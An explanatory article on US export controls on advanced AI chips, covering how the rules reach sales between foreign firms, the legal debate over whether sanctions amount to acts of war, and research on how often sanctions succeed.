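# Enforcing chip export controls against states that treat sanctions as hostile acts

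## What are chip export controls, and how do they reach chips already abroad?

An export control requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology can leave a country or pass between foreign owners. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make them. The rules mainly target China but also cover Russia, Iran, North Korea and other states under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips, and data centres in many countries use them. The controls therefore depend on the conduct of foreign firms and governments, some of which do not share US aims.

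An AI chip is a processor that does a vast number of multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Developers use thousands of these chips together to train a model, which means adjusting its billions of internal numbers using data. They then use more chips to run the finished model for customers. The American firm Nvidia dominates the market, and its main rival, AMD, is also American. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, is the usual standard for comparison. The H200 is much the same processor with more and faster memory, and the B200 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell.

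Nvidia owns no chip factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes its AI chips. The high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and a handful of American and Japanese firms supply most of the other equipment. This concentration is partly due to cost, since a leading factory takes tens of billions of dollars to build. Much of the rest is due to the experience required, since production takes hundreds of steps and a newcomer learns to make working chips only by making many faulty ones. A government that wants to restrict supply has few firms to regulate, but most of them answer to governments other than that of the United States.

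### Coercion and denial

A sanction is a restriction on trade, finance or travel that a government imposes on a state, firm or person for a political purpose. An export control restricts exports of particular goods by requiring licences. By the first definition, a chip export control aimed at China is also a sanction. Secondary sanctions penalise firms or banks in third countries for any dealings with the target, not only trade in particular goods.

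Such measures can aim at coercion or denial. Coercion means pressing the target to change its policy and offering relief if it does. Denial means trying to keep a capability from the target whatever its policy. The chip rules, as written, are mostly denial. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) states that its purpose is to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips. It describes the threat as China's military modernisation, which Beijing is very unlikely to give up in exchange for processors. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took the same approach. David Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, summarises it as a call to deny advanced computing power to foreign adversaries.

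If the aim of the controls is denial, their success depends on how many chips the target gets, what it pays for them and how late they arrive, each compared with what it would have had without the controls. Beijing's refusal to change course is therefore no evidence of failure. Suppose a state wants a million chips and obtains a hundred thousand through smugglers, at twice the price and a year late. The policy has largely succeeded, even though the state has conceded nothing. BIS reasoned this way when companies asked for longer notice of new rules, replying in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that six months' warning in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts. Any assessment also has to include the controls' drawbacks, above all any push they give to China's own chip industry.

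American practice has been less consistent than the rules. Washington blocked sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December it approved sales of the H200, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes as Nvidia's second-best AI chip. The law firm Miller & Chevalier, in its *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), sees export controls being used increasingly as a tool of foreign policy and less purely for national security. If Washington licenses chip sales in exchange for a trade concession, the controls have worked as coercion but failed to deny China the chips.

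The quantity is hard to count because chips for China use the same limited memory and factory capacity as chips for everyone else. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimates that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. That figure assumes memory makers cannot expand supply at all, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

### How a US rule binds a sale between two foreign firms

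A server maker in Taiwan might sell machines containing H100s to a company in Malaysia whose parent company is in China. Neither the buyer nor the seller is American, and the servers never enter the United States. Several tests, applied in turn, determine whether the seller needs permission from the US government.

The first is whether the goods fall under US rules. American-made goods do, wherever they are. Sending them from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and passing them to a new user or a new use within one country is an in-country transfer. Either may need a licence, as the original export did. A product finished abroad may still be covered. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, moved assembly and testing of some partly US-made machines to South Korea after the US put a customer on a restricted list. Its compliance staff reasoned that the Korean work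 had turned the machines into foreign goods. BIS disagreed, and in February 2026 the company and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the sales and the most the statute allows.

The H100s in the example came out of a factory in Taiwan, so American origin does not settle the matter. The foreign direct product rule does. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a good made abroad falls under US rules in either of two cases:

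- it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software;
- it comes from a plant that is itself such a product, or that has a "major component" which is.

A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One American-derived machine on the line is therefore enough, and an advanced chip factory without one would be hard to find. The rule has several versions, each with its own list of goods and destinations. BIS added the versions for advanced chips and for supercomputers in October 2022. It later explained that it did so because many of the chips it wanted to control came from foreign manufacturers that relied on US software, technology or tools.

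An item covered by US rules does not always need a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the requirement depends on the item's class, destination, end user and end use. The H100 is in a controlled class. Malaysia was for years a destination that needed no licence, but since October 2023 the nationality of the buyer's parent company has also counted. A firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China comes under the licence requirement anywhere in the world. BIS reviews such applications under a presumption of denial, so the Taiwanese seller must apply to Washington and should expect a refusal. Had the buyer been Malaysian-owned, the seller would have needed no licence until BIS added a requirement in November 2026. That difference gave smugglers a reason to present a Chinese buyer as a Malaysian one. This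 is a form of diversion, which means passing a controlled good from its declared buyer or destination to a forbidden one.

Whether a sale needs a US licence can depend more on the buyer than on the chip. The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. BIS applies special versions of the foreign direct product rule to some of these organisations, and the version for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, has no performance floor. It covers even ordinary goods if specified US technology or equipment was used to make them and the seller knows that the listed firm is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. Miller & Chevalier report that in June 2026 BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million on two German subsidiaries of Bosch for selling German-made sensors and automotive software without a US licence. The subsidiaries had made the products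 in plants that used American-derived chipmaking equipment and microcontrollers, and supplied them knowing that Huawei or its affiliates were the end users.

By long-standing policy, though, the list covers only the organisations and addresses it names, so a subsidiary with a different name can fall outside it. In September 2025, BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule within two months because of trade negotiations with China.

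Finally, a seller may need a licence because of the end use, even if the buyer is unlisted, when the seller knows that the goods will serve a forbidden purpose. For example, the October 2022 rule restricted certain items bound for a supercomputer in China. The rules define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, so deliberately not asking does not protect a seller.

End-use controls also let US rules reach chips already in a foreign data centre. If the chips' use changes, BIS can treat the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the chips do not move. For years, the weak point of this scheme was remote access, in which a customer in another country uses the chips over a network. BIS had advised that renting out computing power fell outside the rules because the company ships nothing to its customer, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts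 Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule of November 2026 departs from that position for large rentals to Chinese-owned firms.

Washington's ability to enforce these rules against foreign firms varies a good deal. A chip factory that loses access to American spare parts and software is in serious trouble. Bosch, which has a large business to protect, reported its own violations. A trading company with a rented office has much less to lose, and its owner can register another. US prosecutors allege that ALX Solutions, a small Californian firm, sent chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. Its founders had set it up 20 days after the licence requirement for those chips began.

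### Total processing performance

BIS sorts chips chiefly by total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. The formal definition, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives it, is twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps times the bit length. The factor of two is there because each step contains a multiplication and an addition; manufacturers' published speeds normally count both already. The H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so:

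TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The main threshold set in October 2023 is 4,800. The H100 scores more than three times that, and a chip working at 16 bits would have to perform fewer than 300 trillion operations a second to stay below the threshold. Multiplying by the bit length prevents a maker from lowering the score by quoting a different number format. At 8 bits the H100 does about twice as many operations a second, so the product is the same.

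TPP also gives a rough way to add up the computing power of different chips. A B200 has a TPP of 36,000, about 2.3 times that of an H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

Chipmakers can design chips to fit under any threshold. The October 2022 rule covered only chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800, until the 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 has over six times the H20's processing power, which puts the H20 well below the TPP threshold of 4,800. But TPP doesn't account for memory, and the H20's memory is fast. A chip running a finished model spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory, which is why Feith considers the H20 useful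 for large-scale deployment despite its low TPP.

The licensing policy of January 2026 uses both measures. According to *The H200 Paradox*, a blog post by the vendor Introl, a chip can qualify for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, narrowly meets these limits, and the B200 does not. This easier review applies only to exports directly from the United States, so the Taiwanese seller in the example could not use it. A licence also does not guarantee a sale, because Beijing is encouraging its firms to avoid American chips, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

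### The chip rules since 2022

- **October 2022:** BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first controls on advanced AI chips and on computers containing them, along with limits on chipmaking machines and supercomputers.
- **October 2023:** BIS simplified the performance test, extended the licence requirement to more countries and applied it to Chinese-owned firms wherever they are.
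- **January 2025:** In the last days of the Biden administration BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme with three tiers of countries, which the Trump administration disowned in May and which BIS never enforced.
- **December 2025 and January 2026:** President Trump announced on 8 December that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and on 13 January BIS replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.
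- **November 2026:** A rule that BIS filed on 16 November and that took effect on the 19th, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), extended the controls to remote access through foreign data centres and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

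## Is a sanction or an export control an act of war?

Under international law, refusing to sell chips to another state is almost certainly not an act of war, because the modern rules on war depend on the use of armed force. An export control can still be unlawful in other ways, such as by breaking a trade treaty, and some governments object to US rules that bind firms in third countries. Several states under sanctions have nevertheless used the language of war. Being wrong about the law would not make their statements safe to ignore, since a government may go to war over a lawful act.

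### Force in the UN Charter

Before 1919 the question hardly arose. Brosche (1974), in *The Arab Oil Embargo and United States Pressure against Chile*, points out that international law then let states go to war even to destroy the legal rights of others, so it had no reason to limit milder kinds of pressure. Article 2(4) of the 1945 United Nations Charter forbids members to use or threaten force against another state's territory or independence. The Charter does not define force or use the phrase "act of war".

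The best evidence that "force" means armed force is how the Charter sets out the Security Council's powers. Under Article 39, the Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order "measures not involving the use of armed force" under Article 41, such as a complete or partial interruption of economic relations. If those measures are not enough, Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land forces, including a blockade. The drafters therefore classed a trade embargo as something other than armed force and a blockade as a military operation. This doesn't prove that every embargo is lawful, because Article 41 concerns what the Council may order and gives individual states no right to impose one on their own.

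At the San Francisco conference, where delegates drafted the Charter, Brazil tried to widen the ban in Article 2(4). Its amendment would have added "the threat or use of economic measures" that were inconsistent with the organisation's purposes. Delegates rejected it by 26 votes to 2. The vote suggests that they meant to leave economic pressure out, but Brosche is less sure, because the US delegate said the drafters wanted an all-inclusive prohibition without loopholes. A delegate who believed that could have voted against the amendment as unnecessary.

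The wording of the UN Charter does not settle the matter either. Other parts of the Charter specify "armed force", which might suggest that "force" in Article 2(4) is broader, but Article 44 also uses "force" alone and clearly means military force. Socialist and developing states argued for the broad reading, saying that a country that lives by exporting a single crop can lose its independence more easily to economic pressure than to an army. Brosche acknowledges the strength of this argument but doubts that anyone could separate such coercion from the ordinary influence that states constantly exert on each other. The Soviet Union championed the broad reading but withdrew development aid from China when the two countries fell out.

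The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression*, annexed to Resolution 3314 of December 1974, defines aggression narrowly, as the use of armed force by one state against another. Its examples include a blockade of a state's ports or coasts by another state's armed forces, but not a refusal to trade. The list is not exhaustive, so the Security Council could in principle find that an economic measure was aggression. The United States, as a permanent member, could veto such a finding about its own chip rules.

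Even if a chip embargo counted as "force" under the broad reading, the target state would have no right to respond with military force. According to Brosche, lawyers agree that the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter applies only to an armed attack.

### The US embargo on Nicaragua

The International Court of Justice ruled on an embargo in 1986, in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and had mined Nicaraguan ports. It had also ended economic aid in 1981, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent in 1983 and imposed a general trade embargo on 1 May 1985. Nicaragua argued that the economic measures together amounted to unlawful intervention in its affairs.

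The Court condemned the mining and the support for the contras, but it found no breach of the customary rule against intervention in the economic measures. Customary rules bind states through their general practice rather than through a treaty. The Court later added that a state need not continue trading longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific legal obligation requires it. The Court stated its finding on intervention in a single sentence without reasons, which weakens it as a precedent. But the finding covers a general embargo, which is far harsher than a ban on one class of chips.

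The United States lost on the treaty claim. In 1956 it and Nicaragua had promised each other freedom of commerce and navigation, and either had to give a year's notice to end the agreement. Washington gave notice on the day it declared the embargo. The treaty did allow measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests, but the Court held that the party invoking the clause could not alone decide what was necessary. It found no evidence that Nicaraguan policies, which Washington had criticised for four years, had become a threat to those interests in May 1985.

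The obvious treaty to apply to chip controls is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which the International Court of Justice did not apply in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment. The agreement's security clause gives governments more discretion than the treaty the Court did apply, because it covers action that a member "considers necessary". China filed a complaint about the chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. A ruling for China would mean that the controls breach trade law, as an illegal tariff does, but it would not make them an act of war.

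### Refusing to sell and stopping other countries' ships

Lawyers distinguish retorsion from countermeasures. Retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as ending aid or declining to sell something that no treaty obliges the state to sell. A countermeasure would ordinarily be unlawful, but the law excuses it as a reply to an earlier wrong. *Economic Sanctions in International Law and Practice* (Asada, 2020) lists the main conditions for a countermeasure. The target must have broken international law, the replying state must first have called on it to comply, and the reply must be proportionate and not involve force.

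A chip control that no treaty forbids is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act that needs no legal justification. If a treaty did forbid it, the United States would have trouble defending it as a countermeasure, because a countermeasure must respond to another state's breach of international law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies the controls by China's military modernisation, which is not in itself a breach. The International Court of Justice observed in the Nicaragua case that a state's armaments are limited only by rules the state has accepted.

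The law is also unsettled on whether a state may take countermeasures over a wrong done mainly to other states. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts such rules, deliberately left the question open in 2001. Asada thinks state practice may be moving towards allowing it, despite objections from Russia and China. Disarmament treaties are a partial exception, because a serious breach by one party can count as an injury to all the others.

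An embargo restricts a country's own exports, while a blockade uses its navy to stop everyone's goods. Asada recounts a dispute from 1966, when Britain was trying to keep oil from Southern Rhodesia, a colony in revolt. Britain stopped a Greek ship on the high seas, and Greece protested firmly. The Security Council then called on Britain to prevent such deliveries through the port of Beira, and Greece did not object when Britain stopped a second Greek ship in similar circumstances. Britain did not need a resolution to forbid its own firms to sell the oil.

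The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Like a blockade, it interferes with sales between two foreign parties, but no warship enforces it. *How the U.S. Stumbled Into Using Chips as a Weapon Against China* (Farrell and Newman, 2023) cites the view of Kevin Wolf, who ran the US export-control system from 2010 to 2017, that the rule reaches every chip "on the planet" made with such technology. Washington enforces the rule with fines and the loss of American supplies, so it is not force in the UN Charter's sense. The legal objection to it concerns jurisdiction, a state's right to make rules for people and events outside its borders.

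### The case against unilateral sanctions

Governments that oppose such measures cite General Assembly Resolution 2131, adopted in 1965 by 109 votes to none, with Britain abstaining. Under it, no state may use economic or political measures to coerce another into subordinating its sovereign rights, or to secure "advantages of any kind" from it. The UN also has a special rapporteur on "unilateral coercive measures", the opponents' usual term for sanctions that the Security Council has not approved. Russia and China have condemned such measures as having no basis in international law. On this view, punishing states is the Council's job, and a country with a large economy should not take it over.

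General Assembly resolutions do not bind states by themselves, as Brosche concedes, though they can help a customary rule to form. The Nicaragua judgment suggests that 21 years after the 1965 resolution, no rule had formed that was broad enough to forbid a trade embargo. The resolution's wording also fits some sanctions better than others. A state that restricts chips only to deny them to the target demands nothing in return, so the control is hard to describe as an attempt to extract an advantage. Withholding chips until Beijing makes a trade concession is much closer to what the Assembly condemned.

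The objection about third countries has more weight. Asada notes that a state imposing sanctions without a UN mandate can face legal problems with third states as well as with the target. Suppose the United States requires a data centre in Malaysia to get a licence before it rents chips to a Chinese-owned company. Malaysia can complain that a foreign government is regulating business on its soil. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted the scholar Chen Hong making a similar point about the November 2026 rule. He said it converts domestic controls into "extraterritorial control over global digital infrastructure" while exempting eligible US companies. The United States argues that it may attach conditions to the chips' use because they derive from American technology. Lawyers dispute how far that argument extends, but if it fails, Washington has infringed Malaysia's jurisdiction rather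 than China's.

### What four governments have said

North Korea made the plainest accusation. In December 2017 the Security Council cut most petroleum exports to North Korea in response to its missile tests, and the country's foreign ministry called the sanctions "an act of war", according to DW's *North Korea slams latest UN sanctions as 'act of war'* (2017). It had already called an earlier round "genocide". The December sanctions had a stronger legal basis than any the United States could impose alone. All fifteen Council members, including China and Russia, voted for them, and binding Council decisions override conflicting treaties.

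In March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Vladimir Putin likened Western sanctions to a declaration of war but added that it had not come to that. Iranian leaders described the sanctions that the United States restored in 2018 as an economic war, a phrase that conveys the scale of the harm without alleging an armed attack.

In their official replies to the November 2026 rule, Chinese officials complained of "economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction" but did not mention war. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, used both phrases on 17 November, the day after BIS filed the rule. "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's term for applying one country's laws to people and firms in others. Global Times reported that the commerce ministry called for consultation the same day and said it would take "countermeasures" if Washington persisted, using the word loosely to mean retaliation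 in general. Xi Jinping has gone further on other occasions. Farrell and Newman report that he blames the United States for a campaign to encircle, suppress and contain China, though he does not claim there that the two countries are at war.

Some Western commentators have used stronger language about the chip controls than Beijing did that day. Palmer (2023), in *'An Act of War'* (New York Times Magazine), quoted C.J. Muse, a semiconductor analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, who said that if someone had described the rules to him five years earlier, he would have replied "that's an act of war". The World Socialist Web Site (2023) reproduced the remark with his next words, to the effect that the countries would have to be at war already. Muse was describing how far the rules went beyond normal peacetime policy, and offered no opinion on the law. Martin Wolf of the Financial Times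 called the controls "an act of economic warfare", in a passage that New Left Review's *Circuits of War* quotes, but then allowed that one might agree with them.

### What such words predict

A government that calls sanctions an act of war may be making a legal claim, sending a bargaining signal or announcing that it intends to fight. The words are often the same, so the most useful test is what the government does next. If it is making a legal claim, it should take the matter to a court or the Security Council. If it is bargaining, it will probably name a condition, retaliate in ways it can reverse and soften its language when the terms improve. If it intends to fight, it has to prepare its forces.

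Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over sanctions, a case that Asada cites, but it argued that they were unlawful, not that they were an act of war. Its expansion of uranium enrichment looks more like bargaining, and a government can litigate and bargain at the same time. North Korea said it would strengthen its nuclear deterrent, which it was already doing, and threatened every state that had voted for the sanctions, which, taken literally, included China, its main trading partner. Within weeks it was holding talks with South Korea. Russia continued its war in Ukraine but did not openly attack the Western states that had imposed the sanctions. China's statements of November 2026 look like bargaining, since they combine a condition, a threat of retaliation and an offer to talk.

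Four cases are too few to support a general rule, and the test can be applied only after a sanction is imposed, which is too late for officials deciding whether to impose it. The test can also mislead, because a state that does not attack may have meant its threat but been afraid to carry it out. In advance, officials can check whether a statement names a specific action or deadline, and whether troops are moving. Mild language offers little reassurance, since a government planning a surprise attack has good reason to avoid talking about war.

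## How often do sanctions achieve their aim?

According to the best-known count, sanctions intended to change a government's policy achieve at least part of their aim in about a third of cases. In the strictest count, the figure is below one in twenty. The two counts cover much the same disputes, but the researchers disagreed about what qualifies as a sanction and whether to credit sanctions or force when a government used both. Nearly all of this research concerns sanctions meant to change a government's behavior, so it applies only in part to export controls meant to deny a state technology.

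### Two counts of the same disputes

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, studied 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat against Ecuador in 2000. Some cases had more than one target or phase, which brought the total to 204 observations. The authors gave each observation two marks from 1 to 4. The first is for how far the sender, meaning the state that imposes the sanctions, got what it wanted. The second is for how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two:

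score = policy result × contribution of sanctions

A score of 9 or more counts as a success, so both marks must be at least 3. If the sender got everything it asked for (4) but the sanctions played only a minor part (2), the score is 8 and the case counts as a failure. By this rule, 70 of the 204 observations, or 34 per cent, were successes. The success rate depended heavily on what the sender wanted.

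| Aim of the sanctions | Observations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy, such as freeing a prisoner | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Change of regime, or democratisation | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Halting a minor military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Impairing military potential | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 33 | 10 | 30% |

A score of 9 means only that the sender achieved part of its goal and that sanctions made a modest contribution. The marks are judgements based on case histories, and another reader could easily give a 2 instead of a 3.

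Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the 40 successes that the previous edition of the same study claimed among 115 cases, and accepted five. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded, the sanctions or the threat of them came first, and there was no more credible explanation for the concession. He attributed 18 of the 35 rejected cases to force, including foreign-backed coups. He found no meaningful concession in eight, classed six as trade disputes, and thought three were impossible to decide. One of the five he accepted was American and Canadian pressure on South Korea in 1975 to give up a nuclear reprocessing plant.

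The two sides disagree about whether sanctions or military force decided cases such as Rhodesia. The United Nations imposed sanctions after the white minority government declared independence in 1965, and white rule ended in 1979. Hufbauer and Schott had counted this as a success. Pape points out that the sanctions had little effect on the economy for ten years, and that the government sought terms only after guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese weapons. He is less convincing on the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France withdrew from Egypt after the United States threatened to block the credits Britain needed to defend the pound. Pape attributes the withdrawal to a Soviet nuclear threat, although a run on the pound was also putting pressure on the British cabinet at the time.

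Pape asked whether sanctions can work alone, whereas Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether they help, which is often the more practical question because governments rarely use one instrument at a time. Pape's method was also biased, because he re-examined the 40 claimed successes and none of the 75 failures, so the success rate could only fall. Kimberly Ann Elliott, a co-author of the original study, disputed his findings in the same journal in 1998, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. He is still right on his strongest point, that sanctions should not be credited with the result when an army has just conquered the target.

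Neither rate is much use for forecasting a particular case. Elliott, in *Economic Sanctions and US Power*, warns that the cases are too varied to generalise from easily. A model combining twelve political and economic factors had a pseudo R-squared below 0.25, on a measure of fit where 1 is a perfect prediction.

### Disputes that end with a threat

Both counts draw mostly on sanctions that governments actually imposed, so they leave out many cases in which the threat alone was enough. Suppose a government threatens sanctions in 100 disputes. In 30, the target gives way at once. In 20, the target refuses and the government drops the matter. In the other 50, the government imposes sanctions, and 10 of those targets eventually concede.

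- **Imposed sanctions only:** 10 successes in 50, or 20 per cent.
- **All threats:** 30 + 10 = 40 successes in 100, or 40 per cent.

Leaving out the threat stage has halved the measured success rate. The targets that cared least about the issue, or had most to lose, conceded before any sanctions began. The rest had heard the threat and decided they would rather face sanctions than concede. Counting threats can also lower the rate if governments bluff a lot. If only 5 of the 100 targets had conceded at once and the government had dropped 45 threats, the overall rate would be 15 per cent, lower than the rate for imposed sanctions.

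The real figures point towards the first version. Hufbauer and colleagues include 11 cases that went no further than a threat, and nine of them succeeded. Leaving out those 11 lowers their overall success rate only from 34 to 32 per cent, but 11 is almost certainly far too few. They concede that they may have missed threats that governments made in private and never carried out. The nine successes are also open to argument. One is the League of Nations' pressure on Greece in 1925 to stop fighting Bulgaria, where Pape says the League had rejected economic sanctions in favour of a naval demonstration.

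Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005*, describe TIES, a larger dataset of more than 1,400 cases that researchers built partly to deal with this problem. The original version covered 1971 to 2000. Morgan and Bapat explain that version 4.0 extended this to 1945–2005 and added a variable marking the cases that involved threats. TIES records whether each dispute ended with the target giving way wholly or partly, the sender giving way, a negotiated settlement, or no resolution. The success rate depends heavily on whether negotiated settlements count as successes. TIES also includes many disputes over trade practices, which Pape would exclude.

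The largest collection of cases is the Global Sanctions Data Base, which the economists Gabriel Felbermayr, Yoto Yotov and others compile. Its fourth release, in 2025, has more than 1,500 cases from 1950 to 2023. It covers only sanctions that were imposed, so it still misses cases in which the threat alone succeeded. Its compilers take the aims largely from official statements and record whether the target met them in full, in part, through negotiation or not at all. In the first release, they found that the success rate rose until about 1995 and then fell. However, governments seldom announce that their policies have failed, and their official statements may not give their real aims.

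Researchers still disagree on the success rate, even with more data. *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the academic consensus at about 40 per cent for conventional trade and financial sanctions, where success means "some meaningful behavioral change". That is a looser test than Pape's, and perhaps than Hufbauer's.

Threats matter much less when sanctions are meant to deny a rival goods than when they are meant to coerce. A government trying to change another state's behavior would prefer the threat to be enough, because then nobody bears the cost of the sanctions. But threatening first gains nothing if the aim is to keep chips from a rival, since the rival will use the warning to stockpile.

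### Why rivals concede less

Some of the resistance that these datasets record may come from what the target expects to happen next. The political scientist Daniel Drezner set out this argument in *The Sanctions Paradox* in 1999. A concession has a price beyond the issue at stake. It may hand the other side a material advantage, such as a weapon given up or a border moved, and it may suggest that more pressure will bring more concessions. Between allies these later costs are small. Between states that expect to clash again, they can outweigh everything else. In simple terms, a target should concede if:

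S > V + F

A target should concede if the harm the sanctions do to it (S) is greater than the value of the disputed issue (V) plus the harm that conceding will do in future disputes (F). If S is 8 and V is 5, an ally for which F is 1 should concede, because 8 is more than 5 + 1. A rival facing the same sanctions over the same issue should hold out if its F is 6, because 8 is less than 5 + 6.

The sender, by contrast, is more willing to sanction a rival than a friend. Sanctions reduce the sender's trade, and when the target is a friend, nothing offsets that loss. When the target is a rival, its losses are partly the sender's gain, so the sender will impose sanctions for a smaller chance of success. The resulting paradox is that governments are quickest to sanction the states least likely to yield.

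Drezner supported the argument with statistical tests and two groups of cases. The first covered Russia's economic pressure on the other former Soviet republics in the 1990s, where those on bad terms with Moscow tended to concede less. The second covered two American efforts to stop nuclear programmes. South Korea, an ally that depended on the United States for its defence, gave up its reprocessing plans in the 1970s. North Korea, an enemy, agreed to a freeze in 1994 only in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors.

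Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions generally succeeded more often when the two sides had been on better terms beforehand. The success rate was 46 per cent of observations where relations had been cordial, 33 per cent where they were neutral, and 19 per cent where they were antagonistic. Seven of the nine successes against antagonists involved military force or the threat of it. But when the sender wanted a modest change, neutral targets gave way more often (68 per cent) than friendly ones (50 per cent).

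Other explanations are possible. Allies trade more with each other and so have more to lose, and many of the sender's adversaries are autocracies, which conceded in 28 per cent of observations, compared with 47 per cent for democracies. Trade looks like the weaker explanation. The sender accounted for about 33 per cent of the target's trade in the successes and 29 per cent in the failures, and trade was seldom statistically significant after controlling for other factors. The paper concludes that both regime type and prior relations matter. However, past relations are only a proxy for expected conflict. The dataset also includes only disputes in which someone used or threatened sanctions, so it cannot show how readily states resort to them. Testing that half of the paradox requires data on disputes in which no one used or threatened sanctions.

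Sanctions intended to impair an antagonist's military potential succeeded in six of 15 observations, or 40 per cent, but none of the six resembles an attempt to extract a concession from a large economy like China's in peacetime. Three come from the two world wars, and the others are Libya, Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, and North Korea's freeze, which later collapsed. The sender's economy was more than ten times the size of the target's in 80 per cent of all observations, whereas the US economy is less than twice the size of China's at market exchange rates.

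### Iran

Both sides of this debate can cite Iran as evidence. From 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or, if taken far enough, material for a bomb. The pressure became severe between 2010 and 2013. The Council tightened its sanctions in June 2010, the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks from American finance if they handled Iran's oil payments, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012. Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half.

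In November 2013, a few months after Hassan Rouhani won the presidency promising to ease Iran's isolation, Iran accepted temporary limits on its nuclear programme. In July 2015 it reached a full agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds, give up almost all its enriched uranium and admit more inspectors. In return, the other parties lifted their nuclear sanctions. The agreement let Iran continue enriching uranium at a low level, even though the Security Council had told it to stop enrichment, and some of the main limits were due to expire after 10 or 15 years.

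The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. It demanded that Iran end all enrichment and change its missile programme and its support for armed groups. Iran kept to the limits for a year and then broke them in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites during a 12-day war. That summer Britain, France and Germany triggered "snapback", the 2015 agreement's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, and the sanctions returned in September. REDRESS's *Sanctions at a Crossroads as U.S. Misuse Continues* reports that Britain and Canada also reimposed measures on people linked to Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Russia and China refused to accept that the UN sanctions were back in force.

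Pressure on Iran had not produced a new settlement by July 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) described strikes across the Gulf, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and new US sanctions on an Iranian oil-shipping network. At the end of the month, Steptoe reported that the United States was strengthening its forces in the region to widen its options in the war with Iran.

A coder has to choose an aim and a date before marking any of this as success or failure.

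| Aim | Judged in early 2016 | Judged in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End all enrichment | Failed | Failed; bombing, rather than sanctions, damaged the plants |
| Limit enrichment and admit inspectors | Succeeded | Lost after the US withdrawal |
| Delay a nuclear weapon | Probably succeeded, by an unknown amount | No known weapon, but war obscures the part that sanctions played |

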